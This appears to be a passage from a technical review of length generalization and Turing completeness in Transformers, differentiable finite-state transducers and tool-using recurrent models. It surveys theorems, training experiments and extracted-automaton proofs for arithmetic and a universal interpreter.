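Tracking five objects through a series of swaps (the cup problem) and evaluating nested true-or-false formulas are both NC1-complete, so neither problem is in TC0 unless the two classes are equal. Earlier work argued that chain of thought makes such problems solvable. Kraus and colleagues agree that suitable weights exist, but show that the idealized learner can't be guaranteed to find a solution that works on longer inputs.

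For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies that the learner fails at infinitely many training lengths if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths. It doesn't specify how fast they must grow, so a model trained on 30 swaps might still handle 60, or 3,000.

Zichao Wei applies the theorem to language. English sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can express any nested formula, so working out whether they are true is also NC1-hard. Wei uses this to explain a gap on a test of unfamiliar sentence structures, where Transformers scored 40.6% and systems with built-in grammatical knowledge scored 70.8%. The theorem can't account for that gap by itself, because the test nests phrases at most 12 deep and formulas of any fixed depth are within TC0.

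### Copying and finding the latest write

Kraus and colleagues trace the problem to two operations that a Turing machine simulation normally needs. One is copying a string that contains repetitions. A Transformer can try to copy by finding where the last few symbols occurred before and writing whatever came next. But in 010011, 01 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second, so the last two symbols don't determine the next one. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, but 20 counts allow only about 10⁶⁰ messages, so Bob would have to write the same copy for many different strings.

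*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou et al., 2024) introduces a chain-of-thought method in which each step copies text from the context with a small change, as a Turing machine changes one cell at a time. Transformers trained this way generalized to longer inputs on addition, multiplication, gradient descent carried out in text, and randomly generated Turing machine programs. The paper also proves that a Transformer can carry out such steps for any Turing machine.

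According to Kraus and colleagues, the method requires that no short sequence of symbols occur twice. This removes the ambiguity in copying but limits the length of the text. With ten different symbols and no repeated sequence of four, a text can have at most 10,003 symbols. The experiments are good evidence that the format of the steps matters, but the method can't extend to every computation.

The other difficult operation is finding the latest write to a tape cell. If a log contains one write of 0 and one write of 1 to the same cell, the counts are equal whichever came last, so they don't determine which symbol the cell now holds.

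### Labels and a log of changes

As a remedy, Kraus and colleagues propose giving each tape cell its own label and recording changes instead of values. Suppose the bit-flipper turns around at the first blank and flips every bit again on its way back. For the input 01, the prompt is 0 c₁ 1 c₂, with each symbol followed by its cell's label. The model then writes four tokens per machine step: the state, the label of the current cell, a separator and the change.

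| Step | State | Cell | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | c₁ | 0 → 1 |
| 2 | A | c₂ | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | A | c₃ | keep |
| 4 | B | c₂ | 0 → 1 |

Before it can write the change in step 4, the model has to know what c₂ contains. For each symbol it computes

balance = (1 if the cell started with this symbol) + (changes to it) − (changes away from it)

For the symbol 1 this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and for the symbol 0 it gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the cell contains a 0. After step 4, the balances are 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. Exactly one symbol has a balance of 1 however often the machine returns to the cell, so the model never has to find the latest record.

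A million-step run takes four million tokens, plus the output. Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine in this format and extend the simulation to longer runs.

However, every cell needs a different label, so the number of labels has to grow with the tape. The model only checks whether two labels match, or moves to the next one up or down, so it never has to recognise a particular label. Each training example starts at a random place in the list of labels, so training also covers labels that short inputs would otherwise never reach.

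A model with a fixed window of N tokens needs about N/2 labels. For a window of 200,000 tokens, that is 100,000 labels, as many as the entire vocabulary of some language models. Each label is a token with its own trained vector, so enlarging the tape means adding weights. The design therefore fails the first section's test of adding memory without changing anything else. Unlike the step-by-step log, it needs a larger vocabulary as well as a longer window.

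### What the new format achieved

Kraus and colleagues trained Transformers with 25 million weights on three tasks, using inputs of up to 30 elements, and tested them on inputs of up to 60. On parity, the E O E format generalized to twice the training length, but the running parity failed. On nested formulas, labels improved results markedly. On swaps of five objects, the model with labels alone generalized to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps, and adding the log of changes helped further.

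These results are from the best runs. For each task and format, the researchers tried seven random seeds with three settings and reported the top three, chosen using examples that included the longer lengths. The five-object task was also hard to train, requiring seven million examples and extra weight in the loss for the most important tokens. When the training length rose to 50 swaps, only one seed generalized, which the researchers attribute to too little training.

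An analysis of errors supports this explanation. In a version with only two kinds of object, labels greatly reduced copying mistakes. On longer inputs, most remaining errors were incorrect state updates, which stayed rare only with the log of changes.

The formats also helped existing language models without further training. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) five worked examples and problems of length 10 to 30. Numbered steps generally improved the results, mostly on the longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing steps. They did much better when code comments recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0".

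### How long do the training examples have to be?

The idealized learner succeeds on any task with a C-RASP program once its training examples are long enough, but the guarantee doesn't include how long that is. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable formula gives the example length needed to distinguish every pair of different programs up to a given size. This holds even for programs whose counts are nested only two deep, which correspond to two-layer Transformers.

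The proof turns equations into strings. For x · y = z, the program accepts strings such as

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

(without the spaces). There are two x's, three y's and six z's, so the string encodes 2 · 3 = 6. The capital letters let the program check that every block has the right size using counts alone. Joining several such strings encodes any system of equations in whole numbers, and the program accepts some string exactly when the system has a solution. If a computable limit existed, one could try every string up to that length to see whether the program accepts any. That would decide whether any given system has a solution, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

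The theorem covers Transformers with fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, where precision grows as log n. With fixed precision throughout, Yang and colleagues found a limit exponential in the network's precision, width and depth, and proved that the worst case is exponential. For example, a one-layer network with p bits can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, it rejects every string with fewer than 65,536 a's. A learner that trains only on shorter strings can't distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

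Both results concern the worst case among all programs of a given size, and many useful tasks are far easier. For example, a program without nested counts can check whether a string has more a's than b's, and learning such a program requires examples only up to a length proportional to the square of its largest constant.

Program size helps explain why trained Transformers fail to generalize on some tasks that C-RASP can describe. One such task is recognizing strings that contain an even number of a's and no more than 50, which C-RASP can describe by listing all 26 allowed counts. Transformers do well at checking whether a string has more than 50 a's, which takes a single comparison. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, a number of examples exponential in the size of the program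 is enough, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. If 50 is replaced by k, the new bound grows exponentially with k for the even-number task but only polynomially for the single comparison. These bounds are upper limits, so they are consistent with the failures but don't prove that training must fail.

### One token among many

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much one input token can affect the output of a single Transformer with fixed weights and unlimited precision. Fixed weights keep all attention scores between some limits −S and S, so in a text of n tokens, no token can receive more than e^(2S)/n of a head's attention.

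After one layer, changing an early token therefore alters the result at position j by at most a multiple of 1/j. The next layer averages over all these altered positions, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n, so the change at the last position can reach a multiple of (ln n)/n. Each further layer contributes another factor of ln n. For L layers the influence of one token is at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

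where C depends on the weights. For four layers and C = 1, this is 0.33 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0026 at a million. Qiao and colleagues also construct Transformers whose sensitivity shrinks at exactly this rate, so the formula can't be improved in general.

In arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the answer. If the correct next token has to score higher than the others by some fixed margin, the model must eventually fail, because one digit in a long enough input can't shift the scores by that much.

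A model that always picks the highest-scoring token needs no margin, so Qiao and colleagues use a different argument for this case. Take two inputs that differ in one token and suppose that the correct steps agree up to a point, where one input requires token a and the other token b. The model writes a for the first input and b for the second only if

u + β > 0 and u′ + β < 0

Here β is the difference between the output biases of a and b, which are constants that the network adds to the tokens' scores. The rest of the score difference is u for one input and u′ for the other. Since u and u′ are nearly equal, β has to fall within a very narrow interval. If f(n) different step sequences are permitted, there are at most f(n)² such intervals, and their total width shrinks to zero as n grows. A model that is exact at every length needs a β that falls into one of them at arbitrarily large n. Training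 therefore produces such a model with probability zero, under three conditions:

- Infinitely many inputs have a different answer when a small share of their tokens changes. The number of changed tokens may grow at most as n^α, with α below 1.
- Training produces weights with a continuous probability distribution, so no exact value has a positive probability.
- The number of permitted step sequences, f(n), grows more slowly than √(n^(1−α) / (ln n)^(L−1)). For arithmetic, where α = 0, this is slightly less than √n.

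### How much do these conditions matter?

The limits on the attention scores can be wide enough that dilution is no problem at any length models handle today. If the right token scores 10 and all the others score −10, it receives 99.8% of the attention among a million tokens and 33% among a billion. Dilution would never be a problem if the scores could grow with log n, as the soft memory lookups in an earlier section also required. The formula is also weak for deep networks. With C = 1 and 32 layers, it exceeds 1 for every text from three tokens up to about 10⁶⁸ tokens.

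Requiring exact answers at every length is even stricter, because a model that multiplied perfectly up to a trillion digits and then made one mistake would count as a failure. A user would want to know how likely the model is to be right up to a particular length, and the theorem doesn't give that probability.

The proof assumes that each input has few permitted step sequences. That is fair for a fixed format like the one Kraus and colleagues use, which allows exactly one chain per input, but not for a language model that explains its work in ordinary sentences. Ten independent choices between two wordings already give 1,024 versions, more than √n for an input of a million tokens, which is 1,000. The proof also relies on output biases, which some language models, including Llama, don't have.

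Real computers round their numbers, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-probability result then no longer holds, because there are only finitely many possible weight settings and a correct one could have a positive probability. They give a separate proof for fixed precision. On a sum such as 1 + 1 + … + 1, the rounded position encoding eventually repeats, and beyond some length the network gives the same answer to two different sums. But with four decimal places, their argument needs more than 100 million repetitions.

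Kraus and colleagues prove that a Transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine, which seems to conflict with Qiao and colleagues' result. However, Kraus and colleagues let the learner choose a new Transformer for each training length, with a vocabulary that keeps growing, while Qiao and colleagues fix both the model and the vocabulary.

### An agent with outside memory

Qiao and colleagues avoid both limits by giving a Transformer short tasks and storing the tape elsewhere. Their agent has two Transformers of fixed precision, a memory and some simple tools. The memory contains the tape, with the machine's state written just before the current cell. For the bit-flipper on 011, the memory after one step is

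1 [A] 1 1

One Transformer checks whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, a tool cuts out the state and the cells on either side of it, here 1 [A] 1. The second Transformer replaces this with 1 0 [A], and a tool puts the result back, which gives 1 0 [A] 1. The second Transformer only receives a short piece of tape, so a longer problem doesn't add irrelevant symbols to its input.

The agent can simulate any Turing machine, using about one cycle per step. Like the system that Schuurmans built around a language model in 2023, it gets its unlimited memory from outside the network. Qiao and colleagues construct the weights by hand, so the theorem doesn't show that training would find them. The design is also inefficient, because the Transformer that checks for halting reads the whole memory in every cycle, and each cycle adds a blank to each end. Over a million steps, this Transformer reads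 about 10¹² symbols, even if the machine uses only a few cells.

For an experiment, they used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. A language model working alone received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning. In the agent version, the same model first chose the next operation and then, in a separate call, calculated it, while tools updated the expression. These are the results for GLM4.5-air, a model from 2025:

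| | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Errors in the order of operations or the arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| Answers cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

With 30 operations, the agent led by 35 percentage points. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion weights each, gained 23 and 18 points at that length. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

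However, the comparison favours the agent, which could write 512 tokens in each call, while the model working alone could write at most 1,024 in total. With two calls per operation, the agent could write up to 30,720 tokens for the longest expressions. Only 11 of the lone model's answers were cut off or badly formatted, so running out of space wasn't the main cause of its errors, though a larger budget might have let it check its work. The experiment also doesn't test the dilution theorem, because an expression with 31 numbers is far too short. It shows that splitting a calculation into small calls can help a model that isn't exact. The agent still chose the wrong operation in 60 problems and miscalculated in 66, and later calls built on these wrong results because they were stored in the memory.

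## Can a finite controller learn an exact universal program from demonstrations?

Qiao and colleagues set the weights of their agent by hand. Papazov and colleagues trained a similar design in November 2025 and published a much larger study of it a year later. Their network's memory is an unbounded grid of cells. At each step the network reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, and then stops or moves one cell left, right, up or down. A Turing machine is the special case that stays in one row.

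### One matrix for each symbol

The group calls its network a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton that produces an output at every step. The network's state h is a list of d numbers, and each step computes

hₜ = A[xₜ] · hₜ₋₁

write scores = B[xₜ] · hₜ₋₁

move scores = C[xₜ] · hₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the symbol in the current cell. Each symbol has its own three matrices, and the network writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. This is a linear recurrent network with no activation functions. With k symbols and r possible moves, it has kd(k + d + r) + d weights, including the starting state. Binary addition, with four symbols, five moves and d = 11, takes 891 weights.

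A DFST with d numbers can imitate any grid machine with d states. The proof marks the current state with a single 1 in h, as permutation–diagonal networks do. If the machine goes from state i to state j when it reads x, column i of A[x] gets a 1 in row j. The columns of B[x] and C[x] mark the correct write and move in the same way. Multiplying each matrix by h picks out the column for the current state, so each step gives the correct write, move and next state. The construction uses only 0s and 1s, so it works at any precision. Because the grid can hold a tape of any length, the class of such networks is universal.

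For example, take a machine that replaces each bit with the parity of all the bits so far. It has two working states, "even" and "odd", which we can write as (1, 0) and (0, 1). (The run ends when the machine stops, so the halting state can be left out here.) Reading a 0 keeps the state and reading a 1 swaps it, so

A[0] = [1 0; 0 1] and A[1] = [0 1; 1 0]

If the write scores list 0 first and 1 second, B[0] and B[1] are the same two matrices. On the input 1011 the run looks like this:

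| Step | h before | Symbol read | Write scores | Symbol written | Move | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | right | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | right | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | right | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | right | (0, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | blank | – | blank | stop | – |

### Parallel training, sequential running

The training data are policy-trajectory observations, which Papazov and Flammarion had studied in theory. For this run, a record would contain the symbols read, the symbols written and the moves, but not the two columns for h. The machine reads a 1 at steps 1, 3 and 4 but writes 1, 0 and 1 respectively, so the learner has to infer that something hidden affects what it writes.

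The network trains by predicting each action in the record. The loss is the squared difference between its scores and a list with a 1 for the expert's choice and 0s elsewhere. Because the record already contains every symbol the expert read, the whole sequence of matrices is known in advance, and a parallel scan can multiply them. The longest training records in the 2025 experiments had 464 steps, which a scan covers in nine rounds. When the network runs by itself, the next symbol depends on what it has just written and where it has moved, so it must take the steps one at a time.

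Training starts with every A[x] equal to the identity matrix. The Jacobian of each step is A[xₜ], so at the start the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes as it propagates back through the state. Every step also has its own target, so the gradient seldom has to propagate through many steps.

### From three digits to five thousand

In the 2026 study, Papazov and colleagues trained networks on records of hand-designed machines that add and multiply using the methods taught in school. They tried nine training schedules for each task. The last column shows how many schedules passed both the random tests and the tests on repeated digits at the maximum length.

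| Task | Weights | Training records | Longest number in training | Maximum tested | Schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

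The 2025 tests stopped at 3,850 digits for binary addition and 180 for decimal multiplication because longer runs didn't fit in the processor's memory. The newer program tests a run in pieces. The networks also pass the kind of repeated-digit test that the Neural GPU failed.

Binary addition had only 25 training records, but a successful run made 500,000 updates with 32 records each, so it used each record about 640,000 times on average. More training didn't always help. In one run, the network handled repeated digits up to a length of 2,630 after 200,000 updates, only 1,062 after 300,000, and the full 5,000 after 400,000.

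Passing at 5,000 digits required 14 correct sums in binary and 110 in decimal. The search tried the maximum length first and stopped if the network passed, so it did not test the shorter lengths in between. The tests used teacher forcing, which let them compute the states with parallel scans. A network that runs on its own groups the same multiplications differently, so its rounding errors differ. In principle, this could change an action in a run of millions of steps.

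### An interpreter with 4,335 weights

The most ambitious task was to learn a universal machine. The expert has 15 states, and it reads a program from the grid in the form of a rule table. Each rule takes up one row. The bit-flipper's rule "in state A, on reading 0, write 1, move right and stay in A" becomes

0, blank, L, 0, L, 0, 1, R

The first entry is the symbol to match. The two L's stand for state A, because the encoding writes each state's number in base 3 with the letters L, R and S as digits. The 0s after them only separate the fields. The last two entries are the symbol to write and the move.

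The expert also has three movable bookmarks and can jump to any of them in one step. To simulate one step of the program, it marks its place on the simulated tape and jumps to the rules for the program's current state. There it finds the row for the symbol it has just read, looks up the next state one base-3 digit at a time, and reads what to write and where to move. Then it jumps back to the tape and carries out the action.

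A network with 15 numbers in its state and 4,335 weights learned this from 75 records of the expert running five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. One program computed parity, two shifted a string sideways, and two came from families of artificial programs that can have any number of states. The trained network then ran these five programs and five new ones without error in tests on inputs of 500 symbols. The new ones included the bit-flipper, the running-parity machine from the example above, and programs that reverse and copy a string. The longest run, for copying, took 15.3 million steps. The tests also used larger versions of the two artificial programs, with 502 and 2,001 states, up from 7 and 21 in training.

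The network learned only one program, the interpreter, and everything specific to the bit-flipper is on the grid, which makes the success on new programs less surprising. That success is still good evidence that the network learned the interpreter's rules rather than memorising the five examples. All three runs with 500,000 updates passed on all ten programs, while the three with 250,000 each failed on one or two.

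### Other controllers and a possible shortcut

Papazov and colleagues repeated the binary tasks with a simple recurrent network and a GRU in place of the DFST, each with 32 numbers in its state for addition and 64 for multiplication. With the same numbers of records, both reached 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. On addition, the simple recurrent network passed by the first check, after 100,000 updates, while the DFST needed 400,000 and the GRU 900,000. The runs had different settings, so the results can't be used to rank the three designs, but they suggest that the records and the external memory matter more than the linear form of the controller. The linear form's main practical advantage is that it can use the parallel scan.

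The group summarizes its method as a controller that can track state, an unbounded environment, and records of an expert's actions. The LSTMs that Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues trained on correct moves in 2015 had most of these elements but still learned a shortcut, and the new networks could have done the same. The 2026 paper constructs a 14-state machine that counts the digits of the first number and stops if it finds a fourth. On all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, it produces the same records as the expert, so no training set of such sums could rule it out.

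Six of the trained configurations had states of 22 or 33 numbers, large enough for this shortcut, and five of them still reached 5,000 digits. In binary multiplication, where the shortcut has 38 states, five out of six also succeeded. Gradient descent therefore seems to lead to the general rule more often than to the shortcut here, but nobody has explained why. The starting weights or the very long training may help. No experiment has separated their effects, so the training method may not carry over to other tasks.

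These larger configurations used a variant of the network that treats its state as a set of probabilities. A softmax turns each column of A, B and C into probabilities that add up to 1, which makes the learned rules easy to read. This variant reached the maximum lengths on binary arithmetic and the interpreter's tasks, but it couldn't fit even very small training sets on decimal addition and multiplication. The probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, so the gradients vanished and learning stopped. The sharpened heads of soft memory had the same problem.

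### From a trained network to a proof

To go beyond finite tests, the group turned its trained networks into small automata and proved those correct. For an ordinary DFST, the procedure runs the network many times and collects the values of h. It links values within a small distance ε of each other and treats each linked cluster as one state. If the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others, it merges those destination clusters. If a cluster gives two different actions for the same symbol, the procedure halves ε and starts again.

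| Task | Expert's states | Extracted states | Runs used | Last run that changed the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 100 | 4th |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 250 | 143rd |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 100 | 42nd |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 2,000 | 1,870th |
| Interpreter | 15 | 44 | 100 | 23rd |

Extraction is simpler for the softmax version. Further training with a growing penalty pushes every column towards a single 1, and the procedure then takes the largest entry in each column. This gave automata for binary addition, binary multiplication and the interpreter, making eight in all.

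Because the extracted automata have more states than the experts, the proofs compare the machines by phases of the expert's work, such as "carry a 1 to the left" or "add with a carry", and pair each phase with one or more states of the extracted automaton. They then require checking that two machines in matching phases write the same symbol, make the same move and end up in matching phases again. Binary addition takes 50 such checks and decimal multiplication takes 1,509. An argument about the layout of the grid shows that these phases cover every valid run, and induction extends the agreement to runs of any length.

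OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs. The researchers checked the arguments, and a program checked the finite lists of transitions. The proofs show that the extracted automata add and multiply numbers of any length exactly as the experts do, and that both extracted interpreters correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty input. One of the interpreters can't start on an empty input, because none of the runs used for extraction began with a blank.

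The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under additional assumptions. For an ordinary DFST, the assumption is that no further run, however long, would change the extracted automaton. The evidence for this is weakest for decimal multiplication, where the automaton changed as late as the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.

The softmax networks need the probability that leaks to wrong states to stay below a fixed limit forever. In the arithmetic networks, no column leaks more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in one step. If every step lost that much and nothing came back, the right state would keep only about 0.25% of the probability after 50 million steps. The real loss is probably far smaller, because stray probability returns whenever the right and wrong states lead to the same next state. This is a reason to expect the leak to stay below the limit, but it doesn't prove that it will. Anyone who needs a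 guarantee can run the extracted automaton instead of the network.

### Has the conflict gone away?

The 2025 paper presented the DFST as a universal design that keeps constant precision, takes constant time per step and trains end to end by gradient descent. The first two claims hold, since a step takes no longer on a full grid than on an empty one.

Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps. The numbers are written side by side in one row, so the expert has to carry each of the 5,000 digits across about 5,000 cells and then walk back. At 684 multiplications per step, the decimal network makes about 34 billion multiplications for a sum that needs some 5,000 single-digit additions. Much of this work comes from the layout, since a grid machine could add the numbers in a few steps per digit if one were written below the other. Still, apart from the interpreter's bookmarks,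 the design has the running time of a machine that moves one cell at a time.

The claim about end-to-end training needs more qualification because no gradient passes through the grid. The correction for every wrong symbol has to come from the expert's record. Without such records, the network would have to learn from rewards and would face the same difficulties as Zaremba and Sutskever. The difficulty of making a universal network trainable has therefore moved from the architecture to the data.

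The researchers designed every expert by hand, so they already had every program the networks learned. The networks had to discover the experts' hidden states. This ability could be useful where people can record a procedure but can't write down its rules, although records of real people would contain mistakes, unlike the ones used here. Algorithms that infer automata from examples are decades old, and comparing them with the networks on the same records would show how much gradient descent adds.

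Earlier work had also combined generalization to much longer inputs with proofs of correctness. According to Papazov and colleagues, a recursive version of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, published in 2017, learned addition from 200 records of adding numbers with up to three digits. It generalized to 5,000 digits and was proved correct for all inputs. Its records also showed where each subprogram began and ended, information that the DFST does not receive.

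In most DFST experiments, the researchers also helped the learner by setting d to the number of states in the expert, which a learner wouldn't normally know. An exact match seems to matter little. For the 11-state binary addition expert, networks with d = 8, 11, 14 and 17 all reached 5,000 digits, while the one with d = 5 failed.

### State space models with tools

The same idea works with networks already used as language models. State space models such as Mamba are linear recurrent networks with a fixed-size state, so the computation per token stays constant. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* which outside tools make such a model more powerful. A tool with finite memory adds almost nothing, because a slightly larger model could simulate the tool itself. Simulating a tool with |M| internal states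 takes about log₂|M| extra bits.

An unbounded tape that the model can read, write and move along makes the class universal, and a one-layer state space model is enough to control it. The construction is almost the same as for the DFST, with one position in the state for each situation of the controller. To check whether two 100-bit strings are equal, a model without tools needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. With the tape, one small controller can compare strings of any length. The task still needs the same amount of memory, but the tape holds it. The theorem doesn't cover learning.

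Zubić and colleagues also show that a linear controller with no outside memory and one update per symbol needs, in the worst case, exactly B − 1 numbers to reproduce the state changes of a machine with B states. The eight-number DFST could use fewer because it only had to match the expert's actions on valid sums.

Researchers at Apple had already trained models of this kind in *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins by proving that a model with a fixed-size state must fail when the number of likely answers exceeds its number of possible states. Neither a chain of thought nor a single tool call helps, because all the information the model has when it starts to answer must fit in its state. The limit is high in practice, since even a 10,000-bit state could distinguish all answers of up to 3,010 digits.

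They also proved that a simple learner can generalize to any length if it can call a memory tool an unlimited number of times. Its training records include the Turing machine's state at every step, which the DFST's records leave out. The learner uses string matching rather than gradient descent to look up what followed each pair of state and symbol, so it succeeds once it has seen all the relevant pairs.

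The experiments did use gradient descent. The models wrote intermediate results and moved pointers over the text to read earlier digits. A Mamba model trained on numbers of up to 5 digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. In the next table, the networks trained on problems of size up to 10, or up to 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each entry gives the largest size at which a network solved more than 5% of the problems, followed by its accuracy at that size.

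| Network | Multiplying by one digit | Multiplying by two digits | Logic graphs | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Transformer, full attention | 20 (79%) | 14 (12%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
| Transformer, 512-token window | 13 (25%) | 20 (33%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

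The Tower of Hanoi result is the best of ten random seeds, and results varied greatly between seeds. A solution for 12 disks takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token counts as failure.

The tool was essential for addition. When Mamba had to predict what the tool would return, it did badly even on short numbers. When it could make only one call, to a calculator, it was perfect up to 5 digits but hardly generalized. However, a fixed-size memory alone can't explain Mamba's success. The Transformer with a 512-token window also has one, so the theorem applies to both, yet this Transformer generalized about as poorly as the one with full attention.

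Malach and colleagues also tested a task whose demonstrations didn't have to come from a hand-written program. The model had to repair a bug in a set of Python files by passing a missing variable through all the functions between two files. Some of the training records came from simple scripts, and others came from a language model with 32 billion weights that used ordinary command-line tools. The researchers kept only that model's successful and shorter attempts, then trained a Mamba model and a Transformer, each with 1.4 billion weights, on code with up to 16 functions.

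With the language model as the expert, the Transformer did better on small sets of files and repaired more than 90% of them. Mamba did better on sets larger than any in training, but only when its training records showed the expert running the code, changing a few files and running it again. It failed on the larger sets when the expert printed all the files first and then made every change at once. Records for such tasks are much easier to obtain than records of a hand-built machine, but even a successful attempt can contain mistakes and detours. There is also no exact target program to compare the trained model with.
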